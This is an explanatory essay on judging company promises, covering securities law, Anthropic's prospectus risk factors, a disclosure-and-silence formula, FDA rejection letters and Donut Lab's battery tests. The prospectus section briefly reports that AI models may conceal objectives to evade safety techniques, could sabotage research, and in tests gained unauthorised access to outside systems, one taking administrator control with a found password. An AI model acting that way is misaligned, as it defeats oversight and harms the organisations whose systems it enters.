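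The company's computing contracts are a better candidate for a costly signal. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, and some agreements require minimum payments even if customers don't turn up, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A company that expected demand to collapse would be unlikely to sign them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, less than a fifth of the commitments, so its suppliers and lenders would bear part of the loss if demand did collapse, as the shops would with Larkfield's penalty. Anthropic may also have signed because running short of computing would be worse than having too much, and it acknowledges that it has underestimated its needs before. The contracts are good evidence that its managers expect a lot of demand, but weak evidence about whether any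 particular model will arrive on time.

### Statements that US law makes more expensive

In the United States, a company that misleads people who buy its shares can face lawsuits from them and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The legal risk depends on how the company words the statement and where it publishes it.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as launch dates and revenue projections. A company can usually defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without good warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. A listed company therefore takes little legal risk when it announces a sincere but hopelessly optimistic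 launch date.

The safe harbour can cover forecasts such as "we will ship in 2028", but not statements of present fact such as "we have a working production line". If a company makes a false statement of present fact, a paragraph of warnings doesn't protect it. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings and private companies like Larkfield, although the general ban on fraud still applies when a private company sells shares.

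Judges also generally dismiss legal claims based on vague praise, such as "world-class team" or "tremendous progress", because they think no reasonable investor would rely on it. Lawyers call such praise puffery. Forecasters can use the same test. If a statement is too vague for a court to punish, a company with a failing product can make it as freely as any other company, so the statement's likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

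Omissions are trickier. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court had to decide when an omission counts as fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule on misleading statements. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined. Its shares fell 41%.

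Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had broken a separate duty to disclose known trends and that this was enough for a fraud claim. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that the rule covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, where the company says nothing about the subject.

If Larkfield tells investors that its alloy survived a million squeezes, but not that it cracked in the next three tests, it has probably told a half-truth. If it tells them nothing about durability, it has made a pure omission, and an investor could not sue under this rule for that alone. A company with bad results therefore has a legal reason to avoid the subject altogether, though what a forecaster should conclude from such silence is a separate problem. The boundary is uncertain because the Court declined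 to explain when a half-truth becomes misleading, as Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* points out.

An error can cost a company the most in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which the Supreme Court has contrasted with Rule 10b-5(b), makes a company liable for leaving required material facts out of that document. Investors suing under section 11 generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, whereas they do under Rule 10b-5. However, the cover page of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

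Suppose Larkfield claims that a production unit has run for 5,000 hours without losing efficiency. In a press interview, 60% of companies that will deliver might say this at the same stage, and so might 45% of those that won't, because some of them are stretching the truth. The ratio is 1.33, so a 10% forecast that Larkfield will deliver rises to 13%. In a registration statement, lawyers would want to see the test records, so perhaps 40% of companies that will deliver could make the same claim, and 10% of those that won't. That ratio is 4, which raises the forecast from 10% to 31%.

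Some companies also say less than they would like to. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It gave neither a price nor a number of shares, and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. Anthropic published the notice under an SEC rule that tightly limits what such notices can include, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take its terse tone for a lack of confidence.

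### Reading a prospectus beside the publicity

A company selling shares to the public has to list the main risks to its business in a document that its executives sign. Comparing that list with the executives' optimistic statements during the rest of the year can be useful, but it needs care because most of the warnings are boilerplate.

Nearly every technology company warns that it may face strong competition, lose important staff or fail to develop products on time. Companies that will deliver include these warnings about as often as companies that won't, so the warnings, like confident interviews, give a forecaster almost no information. Lawyers have a strong incentive to keep adding them, because an investor who sues over a risk that the prospectus described has a weaker case.

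Length is a poor guide for the same reason. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing. They fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The length may reflect a riskier business, but also a larger company with more cautious lawyers.

The most widely reported warning in the filing is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills writes that no company in modern times had gone so far in a prospectus. But the warning does little to help forecast whether Anthropic will deliver what it promises. The company has said such things publicly for years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate is more precise than the filing's "could", which is compatible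 with any probability above zero. The warning is also about the product becoming dangerously powerful, so it isn't much of an admission that the product may not work.

Readers disagree about whether the warnings are candid. Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A document with this many warnings can support either view, which is another reason not to judge it by its general tone.

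Comparing specific promises with specific warnings is more useful. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the cover of the prospectus repeats the commitment. In the risk factors, Anthropic warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan reports that it also warns it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Someone forecasting whether Anthropic will keep its safety commitments should lower the forecast somewhat, because the company has named a particular way it could fail and a reason to expect that failure.

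The risk factors also discuss the race to automate AI research. Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. It included that sentence to explain the danger that a misaligned model could sabotage the work, but the sentence is also a claim about what is already happening, in a document where false claims are expensive. It is therefore better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post, though "large" could cover a wide range of shares. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic is telling investors that its future depends on a technology that is still being developed, which a list of its recent successes would not convey.

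Warnings about what has already happened deserve the most attention because they are specific to the company. Any AI company's filing could say that it may misjudge how much computing it needs, but Anthropic acknowledged that it has already underestimated its needs. That is a reason for forecasters to put a wider range around its other projections. Likewise, any software company might warn that its products could cause security problems, but Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them used a password it found to take administrator control. Mills adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

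Once a company is listed, it has to update its risk factors in later reports, and a forecaster can compare each version with the one before. Most of the text will be identical. If Larkfield goes public and one year changes "our alloy may degrade in use" to "our alloy has degraded in some units", that edit should change the forecast more than anything the founder says when the report comes out.

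## Drawing conclusions from what the company leaves out

Larkfield has published a graph from a 40-hour test, a photograph and a launch price, but no figure for how many squeezes its alloy survives. Securities law rarely forces a private company to publish such a figure, so the forecaster has to decide what the omission means. The alloy may crack, Larkfield may not have finished testing it, or the company may not want competitors to know how good it is.

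### Why silence can mean the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that outsiders should assume the worst when a company withholds information. When buyers do this, every firm that can prove its quality will disclose it, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose four companies sell similar air conditioners, and their alloys last 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Buyers know these four figures but not which company has which. Each company knows its own figure and can publish a free certificate that nobody can fake. Buyers pay more for a machine they expect to last longer.

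1. If all four companies stay silent, buyers expect the average of 5 years from each. The company with the 8-year alloy can charge more by publishing, so it does.
2. Buyers now know that the silent companies have the 2-, 4- and 6-year alloys, which average 4 years. The company with the 6-year alloy publishes.
3. The two remaining alloys average 3 years, so the company with the 4-year alloy publishes.
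4. Only the company with the 2-year alloy is still silent, and buyers know exactly what it is hiding.

Silence reliably indicates a poor product only if the company knows its product's quality and can prove it cheaply, and buyers notice that something is missing and work out why. If any of these conditions fails, some companies with decent products will stay silent too.

The cost of proof can keep a company silent. If a certificate costs as much as buyers would pay for an extra 1.5 years of life, the company with the 4-year alloy can publish and be left with the price of a 2.5-year machine after paying for the certificate. If it stays silent, as the company with the 2-year alloy does, it gets the price of a 3-year machine. It therefore stays silent, and unravelling stops one step early. Helping a rival copy the alloy would be a similar cost.

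In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye analysed the case in which a company may not yet know its own quality. Suppose there are eight companies, two with each alloy, and only one of each pair has tested it. The four untested companies have nothing to publish, and their alloys last 5 years on average. A company whose test shows that its alloy lasts 4 years can now stay silent, and buyers can't tell it from the untested ones. The silent group consists of the four untested companies and the two with bad results, so buyers expect a silent company's alloy to last (4 × 5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 6, or about 4.3 years, which is better than the 4 years the company could prove. This works because a company can prove that it has a test result but can hardly prove that it doesn't.

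### A formula for silence

Dye's case is close to Larkfield's and leads to a formula forecasters can use. Let p be the probability that a component works, before considering the company's silence. Let k be the probability that the company already knows whether the component works and would publish only good news.

Suppose p is 0.6 and k is 0.8, and imagine 100 companies in this position. The component works at 60 of them. Of those, 48 know it and publish, and 12 don't know yet and stay silent. The component fails at the other 40, and all of them are silent, either because they know or because they don't. That makes 52 silent companies, and the component works at 12 of them, or 23%. In general:

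probability after silence = p(1 − k) ÷ (1 − kp)

If k is only 0.2, the same silence lowers the probability from 60% to 55%, because most companies with a working component wouldn't know it yet.

Some companies with good news also stay silent to protect a secret. If half do, 24 of the 48 companies that would have published stay silent. The component then works at 36 of the 76 silent companies, or 47%. The formula accounts for this when k becomes k × d, where d is the share of companies with good news that publish it.

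| Chance the company knows (k) | Probability after silence if all good news comes out | If half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 47% |

Silence multiplies the odds that the component works by 1 − kd. The forecaster needs to estimate only the product kd, which is the chance that a company with a working component would have published the fact by now. Past successes can provide that estimate. If six of ten companies that eventually delivered a durable product had published a durability figure by two years before launch, kd is about 0.6, and silence at that stage lowers a 60% probability to about 38%.

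The formula applies to one component, not to the whole plan. In the first section's chain of estimates, Larkfield had about a 15% chance of delivering on time and to specification. If the estimate for durability in that chain was 60%, and silence lowers it to 23%, the chance of delivering falls to about 6%. But if the forecaster started from a base rate for similar companies, most of which were just as silent at this stage, the base rate already reflects the silence, and only unusual silence should lower the estimate further.

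If the company is still silent a year later and k has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the forecaster should go back to the original 60% and apply the new k, which gives 23%. Starting from last year's 55% would count part of the silence twice and give 19%.

The formula also holds only if every company with a failing component stays silent. If a fifth of them publish something that looks like good news, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which makes silence slightly weaker evidence of failure.

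### Working out what the company must know

The best guide to k is how long the missing test takes. Suppose Larkfield's machine squeezes its alloy once every two seconds and runs for 1,000 hours each summer. That is 1.8 million squeezes a summer, or 18 million in ten years. A laboratory rig that squeezes a sample ten times a second would reach 18 million in three weeks. Larkfield has had plenty of time to run that test, so k should be high. But it can't yet know how the alloy behaves after ten years of damp and dust, so its silence about outdoor ageing means very little.

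You can also infer what a company knows from its other statements. Larkfield's 40-hour test involved about 72,000 squeezes, so the company must know whether the alloy survived those. It has announced a price, which is hard to do responsibly without estimating the manufacturing cost. If it offers a ten-year warranty, it has presumably estimated how many machines will be returned. If a company won't discuss a fact that one of its decisions depends on, it either knows the fact and is withholding it or made the decision without knowing it, and neither is reassuring.

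A company's past disclosures also matter. If Larkfield published the squeeze count for each of its first three alloys but not for its fourth, it has shown that it measures squeeze counts and doesn't consider them secret.

A low k can itself be a bad sign, because a company can avoid a test whose result it might have to reveal. In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite modelled sellers who do this. A forecaster who finds that Larkfield has never run a three-week durability test should treat that as separate evidence, since few companies confident in their alloy would put the test off.

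### How people respond to silence in experiments

Unravelling also depends on the audience being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. They paired 324 people anonymously for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could only report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses.

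In theory, senders should report every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. When players kept the same role throughout and never learned the results, senders reported 97% of 5s, 95% of 4s and 82% of 3s, but only 42% of 2s, and 11% of 1s.

Senders with a 2 did better by hiding it, because receivers guessed 2.24 on average when a sender said nothing. The senders seem to have understood this, since their average answer was 2.27 when Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed. The hidden numbers averaged 1.73, so receivers overestimated them by about half a point.

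A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 would instead have guessed too low, by 0.73 on average, because so many senders with a 2 were silent. The forecaster needs to know how the companies behave and can't just assume the worst, so the formula uses an estimated k instead of the theoretical answer.

Feedback helped a lot. In other sessions, players switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Over the last 15 rounds, these receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the sender was silent, and the true average was 1.46. When the payoffs were ten times as high, receivers still lost about the same percentage of what they could have earned. Showing players how often senders had reported each number over all 45 rounds didn't help either. Receivers seem to have needed to see their own mistakes immediately. Someone judging a technology company rarely can, because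 the hidden fact may take years to come out.

A company can usually disclose several things, and publishing only some might make the missing ones more conspicuous. For example, Donut Lab, a battery company, published tests that left out some of the properties it had advertised. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) adapted the game so that senders had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Senders revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s when they had two numbers, compared with 16.5% when they had only one. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other was revealed, but receivers weren't. Their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, in both versions.

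In theory, a sender who reveals just one number can only be hiding a 1, so Farina and Leccese's receivers should have been more suspicious. Larkfield is in a similar position to that sender. It has published an efficiency graph, so it can release test results and has no general policy of secrecy. That makes its silence about durability more worrying than the same silence from a company that publishes nothing.

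Companies can also give vague information instead of staying silent. In *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), some senders could report a range instead of an exact number, as long as the range contained the true number. The numbers ran from 0 to 5, and a sender with a 2 would typically say "2 to 5". The best response is to guess the bottom of the range, because a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5". Many receivers guessed the middle instead. On average, the true number was 13% of the way up from the bottom of the range, while receivers' guesses were 25% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

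If Larkfield says its alloy survives "more than 100,000 squeezes", the forecaster should assume a number close to 100,000, which is less than a tenth of one summer's use. The claim "up to 50% less electricity" is even weaker, because it gives the top of the range but not the bottom.

People may also be less suspicious when they don't want the bad news to be true. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) had senders give receivers vague information about the receivers' own ranking in an IQ test. Receivers chose the suspicious interpretation less often than in a neutral version of the game when it meant they had ranked badly, but about as often when it was flattering. The experiment was about intelligence, not products, but someone who owns Larkfield shares or badly wants cheap, clean cooling could easily make the same mistake. One precaution is to estimate k for a rival company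 with the same gap, then use that number for Larkfield.

### What drug companies leave out of their announcements

Corporate silence is hard to study outside the laboratory because researchers usually can't see what a company is hiding. Drug approvals are an exception. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems, so the company certainly knows the bad news. For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential, and the public depended on the company's own account.

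FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' press releases (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*). The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. For another 13, the press release included none of the FDA's statements. In total, the companies mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

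Kurt Karst and Josephine Torrente, two lawyers who write about drug regulation, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) that the raw percentages don't show how many of the 687 statements mattered. They also accused the FDA of using the study to campaign for publishing the letters. Their objection to the percentages is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, since a press release can reasonably leave out minor points. It is much weaker when the release omits extra deaths or a demand for a new clinical trial, which can delay a company by years.

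The figures on new trials also show how much an outsider can learn when a company doesn't mention bad news. The FDA called for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 of the 61 letters, or 52%, and the companies' press releases mentioned this in 19 of those cases. If no company announced a trial that the FDA hadn't requested, the public heard nothing about a new trial in the other 42 cases. The FDA had called for one in 13 of those, or 31%. Hearing nothing was therefore mildly reassuring, since it lowered the chance of a requested trial from 52% to 31%, but it didn't show that no trial was needed.

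Companies disclose even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA refuses to review an application because it is incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these refusals from 2008 to 2017. Applicants disclosed only 16 of the refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for them. The hidden information mattered, because by July 2019 the FDA had approved only 38 of the 98 applications involved, and companies had not resubmitted 37 of them.

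Companies with shares traded in the US disclosed 14 of 42 refusals, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and that company was preparing to list its shares. Silence from a listed company is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't had a refusal, but silence from a private company is almost no evidence, because the company would probably have kept quiet either way. Larkfield is private, so the absence of bad news from it is not reassuring.

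In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with more than 200 for drugs it had since approved. It said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons and cited the 2015 study. The study measured what companies left out, not whether their statements were false, so the FDA overstated the finding. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

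A company that gives a misleading account of a drug's rejection now risks quick contradiction by the FDA's published letter. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that investors may sue over differences between the company's account and the letter. Some companies may already be more open. Disc published the rejection letter for its drug bitopertin when it announced the decision, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. One observer, who had seen no formal analysis, told BioSpace that companies seemed to be giving more detail.

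The FDA paused the new policy in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition against it, then released 14 more letters in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports. A forecaster who finds no letter in the database therefore has to check whether the FDA was publishing at the time, because a missing letter during the pause was no evidence that the FDA had approved the drug.

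### Moderna's secrecy

People who defend a secretive company often cite Moderna, which makes medicines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for building proteins. In September 2016 the health news site STAT reported that Moderna had raised enormous sums without publishing data to support its technology, and had required some job candidates to sign confidentiality agreements before interviews. Four years later, Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was 94% effective in a trial of about 30,000 people, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use.

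An outsider who assumed in 2016 that Moderna's silence meant failure would have been badly wrong. But Moderna's success is weaker evidence against that kind of inference than it looks, because the company was working on more than one thing. It initially aimed to have patients' bodies make proteins they lacked, which would require repeated doses over many years. In January 2017 STAT reported that a treatment of this kind, for a rare liver disorder, had run into safety problems in animals. Vaccines need only a few small doses, and Moderna's first three approved products were all vaccines.

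An outsider can apply the formula to each plan separately. Suppose that in 2016 they gave the repeated-dose treatments a 30% chance of working. Moderna had been experimenting on animals for years, so k might have been 0.7. It also had rivals and patents to worry about, so perhaps half the companies in its position would have kept good news quiet. The silence would then have lowered the chance to 22%. Suppose the outsider also gave the vaccines a 50% chance. Human trials had barely begun, so k might have been 0.3, and the same silence would have lowered the chance only to 46%.

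This shows that the same secrecy can be a real warning about one plan and nearly irrelevant to another. The formula might still not have worked in 2016, because sensible-looking numbers are easy to choose after the fact.

Moderna also had less need to persuade the public, because it could show its data privately to partners. In 2013, AstraZeneca, a much larger drug company, agreed to pay it $240 million up front. A company that can raise money this way has less to gain by publishing, which lowers d and makes its public silence less informative.

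One secretive company's success does not show how often such companies succeed. Theranos, a blood-testing company, was also secretive, and it closed in 2018 after its technology proved unreliable.

### Good reasons for silence, and what they don't cover

A company with a working product can have honest reasons to say little. Rivals may copy the product, a partner's contract may forbid disclosure, or lawyers may worry that a remark about safety will be used in a lawsuit. The company may also worry about setting a precedent. If Larkfield publishes its squeeze count every month, people will draw conclusions the first time it doesn't. Jin and colleagues mention models of the precedent problem and of the effect of lawsuits.

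Karst and Torrente point out that drug companies regularly monitor public listings of one another's studies. The petition against the FDA also included a complaint that some published letters still contained confidential details, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

But a good reason for hiding one fact seldom covers everything else. The FDA removes trade secrets from its letters before publishing them, and what remains can still describe the problems with a drug's safety or effectiveness, as FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains. Larkfield could separate its secrets from its results in much the same way:

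| What Larkfield might need to hide | Why | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy's composition | A rival could copy it | How many squeezes sealed samples survived at an outside laboratory |
| An invention it hasn't yet tried to patent | In many countries, publishing first can forfeit the patent | Performance figures that don't reveal the design |
| How it shapes the alloy | Process secrets are hard to protect once they are out | How many complete machines it has built, and how many still work |
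| Its customers' names | Contracts may require confidentiality | The number of paid orders, and whether customers can cancel them |
| Results from an unfinished test | Early results may mislead people | The test plan and the date when it will publish the results |

Some of these reasons expire. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after a company files them, so "we are waiting for the patent" is a poor excuse three years later. Similarly, once the date promised in a published test plan has passed, the company almost certainly knows the result, so k is close to 1.

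The forecaster can sometimes rule out secrecy as an excuse by asking for something that reveals no secret. Suppose an outside laboratory offers to test sealed samples of Larkfield's alloy for free and publish only the number of squeezes. With a 60% starting probability and a k of 0.8, the chance that the alloy was durable was still 47% after ordinary silence, because half the companies with good news might have been protecting a secret. If 90% of the companies protecting a secret would accept the laboratory's offer, and all the other silent companies would decline, a refusal lowers the chance to about 26%.

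## Checking the tests and demonstrations a company publishes

Suppose Larkfield agrees to outside testing, and a laboratory confirms that one of its machines uses half the electricity of a conventional air conditioner. How much this result should raise the forecast depends on how the machine was chosen. Hand-built prototypes vary, so suppose a machine built to a good design has a 95% chance of passing and one built to a poor design has a 10% chance. If the laboratory picked the machine at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If Larkfield built ten machines, measured them privately and sent the best one, a poor design would pass 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the time. A good design would almost always pass, so the ratio falls to about 1.5, even though the laboratory's measurement is just as accurate.

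When a company calls a test independent, it usually means only that somebody else held the instruments. A forecaster should ask six more questions:

1. Who chose the test? A company that writes the test plan can leave out whatever it is worried about.
2. Who supplied the sample? A machine that the laboratory bought in a shop is worth far more than one the company picked.
3. Is it the product that the company promised? A prototype may share little with the version customers will get.
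4. Which of the claimed properties did the laboratory measure? It helps to list the claims first and tick them off, because a long series of good results can make an untested claim easy to forget.
5. Did a single unit show all of them? Engineers can often improve one property by giving up another.
6. Is the full report public? A summary may leave out the failures, or a basic fact such as the sample's weight.

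These questions also apply to live demonstrations, although the company usually controls nearly everything in a demonstration. Donut Lab, which published a series of tests during 2026, is a good case for trying out these questions.

### What Donut Lab promised in January

Donut Lab is a Finnish start-up that split off from Verge Motorcycles in August 2024. At the CES technology show in January 2026, it announced that it had a solid-state battery ready for production, and Verge was going to be the first company to use it. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, lithium ions travel between two electrodes through a liquid called the electrolyte. A solid-state battery has a solid electrolyte, which could make it safer and let it store more energy for its weight.

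THE PACK's *Whistleblower questions Donut Lab’s battery promises as Verge Motorcycles deliveries slip* lists Donut Lab's claims for its battery: an energy density of 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), a full charge in five minutes, 100,000 charge cycles, operation from −30 to 100 °C, and a lower price than existing car batteries. Donut Lab also said the battery needed no lithium. According to InsideEVs' *A YouTuber Debunked Donut Lab's Solid State Claims*, typical lithium-ion batteries have half that energy density and last a couple of thousand cycles.

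Most of these claims were specific enough to check. In a press release quoted in RideApart's *Donut Lab's Solid-State Battery Might Not Be a Solid-State Battery*, the company promised a charge "to full in just five minutes without limiting charging to 80%". It also promised the first deliveries in the first quarter of 2026. It offered no evidence at the time, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the companies pointed to those deliveries as the proof. The deliveries would have been excellent proof, because any customer could have given a motorcycle to a laboratory for testing.

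Donut Lab's claim of 100,000 battery cycles was doubtful on arithmetic alone. At ten minutes for each full charge and discharge, that many cycles would take about 23 months, and the company was only about 17 months old. Unless a supplier had started the test earlier, the figure must have been projected from a shorter test.

### The tests in February and March

Donut Lab hired VTT, Finland's national research centre, to test its battery cells, a type VTT called V1. Donut Lab supplied the cells and wrote the test plans.

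The first test measured charging speed. Engineers express this as a C-rate: 1C fills a cell in an hour, and 11C would fill it in about 5.5 minutes. Haavisto and Hentunen (2026), in *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 Charge Performance Test*, charged one cell at 11C. In the two uninterrupted runs, it reached 80% in 4.6 and 4.9 minutes and 100% in 7.3 and 8.0 minutes. They paused another run when the cell's surface reached the 90 °C safety limit.

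The test charged the cell very fast, but not fully in five minutes. It could not have confirmed the claim, because a full charge takes about 5.5 minutes even at a steady 11C, and five minutes requires 12C.

Haavisto and Hentunen did not publish the cell's weight, although weighing it would have taken a minute. Donut Lab's specification listed the cell's energy as 94 Wh, so Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, calculated that the cell would have to weigh about 235 grams to reach 400 Wh/kg. A company certainly knows its own cell's weight, so k was close to 1 in the formula for silence.

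VTT next discharged a cell in a hot chamber. *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 High Temperature Performance Test* (Hentunen, 2026) reported that the cell delivered 110.5% of its room-temperature capacity at 80 °C and 107.1% at 100 °C. After the 100 °C run, the cell's pouch had lost its vacuum, but the cell still charged normally.

CleanTechnica's *Donut Lab Battery Works at 100° Celsius, Proves More Skeptics Wrong* (2026) concluded from this that "It is solid state." VTT did not draw that conclusion. It did not examine the sample's contents, and Hentunen described the sample as something "which the customer identified as a solid-state battery cell". InsideEVs later pointed out that advanced lithium-ion cells can also survive 100 °C in a stress test. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a cell is solid-state. Electronic Design's *VTT Report on Donut Lab’s Solid-State Battery is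 a Nothingburger* had already objected that VTT's early data were indistinguishable from those of an ordinary lithium-ion cell.

In a third test, a cell kept 97.7% of its charge after ten days, as Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery retains 97.7% charge after 10 days* reports. The headline claims in January did not include keeping charge for ten days, and ordinary batteries can do it too.

In March, VTT took the cell that had lost its vacuum and ran it through 50 fast cycles. *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 5C Cycling Test of a Damaged Cell* (Hentunen, 2026) reports that the cell's capacity fell from 24.7 to 11.2 ampere-hours (Ah), a loss of 55%, and that it swelled by 17%. This weakens the claim about operating at 100 °C, because the cell may have been less healthy after the hot test than its normal recharge suggested. The result does not show how long a healthy cell lasts, and without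 a healthy cell going through the same 50 cycles, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the heat and how much from the fast charging.

By late March, Donut Lab had published five VTT reports. Eight days before the delivery deadline, Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery* (2026) pointed out that none of them covered energy density or the cycle life of an undamaged cell. According to the University of Maryland's *Wachsman comments on solid-state battery readiness*, solid-state battery expert Eric Wachsman thought the laws of thermodynamics did not rule out the company's claims but considered the data insufficient. Of the five questions about viability, the tests did not settle the first and barely addressed the third.

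Verge's chief executive told InsideEVs (2026) that the earliest orders would start in the first quarter and that new American orders would arrive in the fourth. When the first quarter ended on 31 March, the companies announced the "first production motorcycle", but they explained in a video for reservation holders that the first bikes would join Verge's own fleet to help refine the manufacturing. Donut Lab's chief executive, Marko Lehtimäki, later said that the cell VTT tested "is not even the cell that's going to be shipped to customers". His statement answers the third question on the checklist for all the V1 results.

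### The June investigation

Donut Lab's critics found their best evidence in the company's own tests. In May, VTT measured how much a V1 cell swells as it charges. *Donut Lab Battery V1 swelling test* (Smolander, 2026) reports that the cell expanded by about 4.4%, with a visible feature in the expansion curve at around 70% charge.

In June, Ryan Hughes, a battery researcher who runs the YouTube channel Ziroth, published an investigation in which all of the more than 20 battery experts he consulted concluded that the cell was lithium-ion. CT Coatings, the German supplier behind the technology, had promised a sodium-ion battery. Electrek's *Donut Lab’s ‘solid-state’ battery exposed as regular li-ion in damning investigation* (2026) describes two main pieces of evidence. At half charge, the cell measured 3.7 to 3.8 volts, which is normal for lithium-ion, while sodium-ion cells do not go much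 above 3.5. The swelling curve also had a kink like the one that appears when lithium ions rearrange inside graphite, which sodium ions do not fit into.

Hughes also estimated the cell's energy density at 298 Wh/kg by dividing the company's specified 94 Wh by 315 grams, the weight Donut Lab had shown at CES. VTT had measured about 91 Wh at normal speed, so the true figure might be nearer 289 Wh/kg. The weight is uncertain because the cell at CES may not have matched the one at VTT, but VTT's cell would have had to be 80 grams lighter to reach 400 Wh/kg.

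This evidence strongly suggests that V1 contained lithium and fell well short of 400 Wh/kg. It is weaker evidence about the electrolyte, because voltage and swelling depend mostly on the electrodes, and many companies are developing solid-state batteries that use lithium. A forecaster who had estimated the probabilities of "contains no lithium" and "has a solid electrolyte" separately would have lowered the first a lot and the second less. The number of experts adds less support than it seems to, because they were all looking at the same curves.

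Smolander's report also contains a hint about cycle life. Before the swelling test, and after other tests that Smolander did not list, the cell held 22.7 Ah, 13% less than its rated 26 Ah. If it started near its rating, it had already lost more capacity than a battery with a 100,000-cycle life should lose in tens of thousands of gentle cycles, though rough treatment could explain the loss.

Donut Lab denied any wrongdoing. It told InsideEVs, "We stand fully behind the technical data and commitments we have provided", and said the battery was on schedule. Electrek reported that the company had raised about $25 million from more than 1,300 mostly small investors, and that Finnish authorities were reportedly looking into the matter.

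### A cell that reached 409 Wh/kg

In September, Donut Lab finally published an energy density measurement, and it was higher than the company had promised. Hentunen (2026), in *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*, weighed and measured a single cell, discharged it, and calculated 409.3 Wh/kg and 804.7 Wh/L. Anyone who had thought Donut Lab was unlikely to produce a 400 Wh/kg cell in 2026 should have raised their estimate sharply that day.

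The result is much weaker evidence about the other claims. VTT tested a new type of cell, V1.5, which it described as an "energy-optimised variant" of V1. It discharged the cell at 0.1C, which takes about ten hours, and over a wider voltage range than the one recommended for V1. Both choices tend to increase the energy a cell delivers. Designers can also store more energy by making the electrodes thicker, which usually slows charging. The 409 Wh/kg result came from a different cell than the one that charged to 80% in five minutes, and nobody has published a test in which one cell does both.

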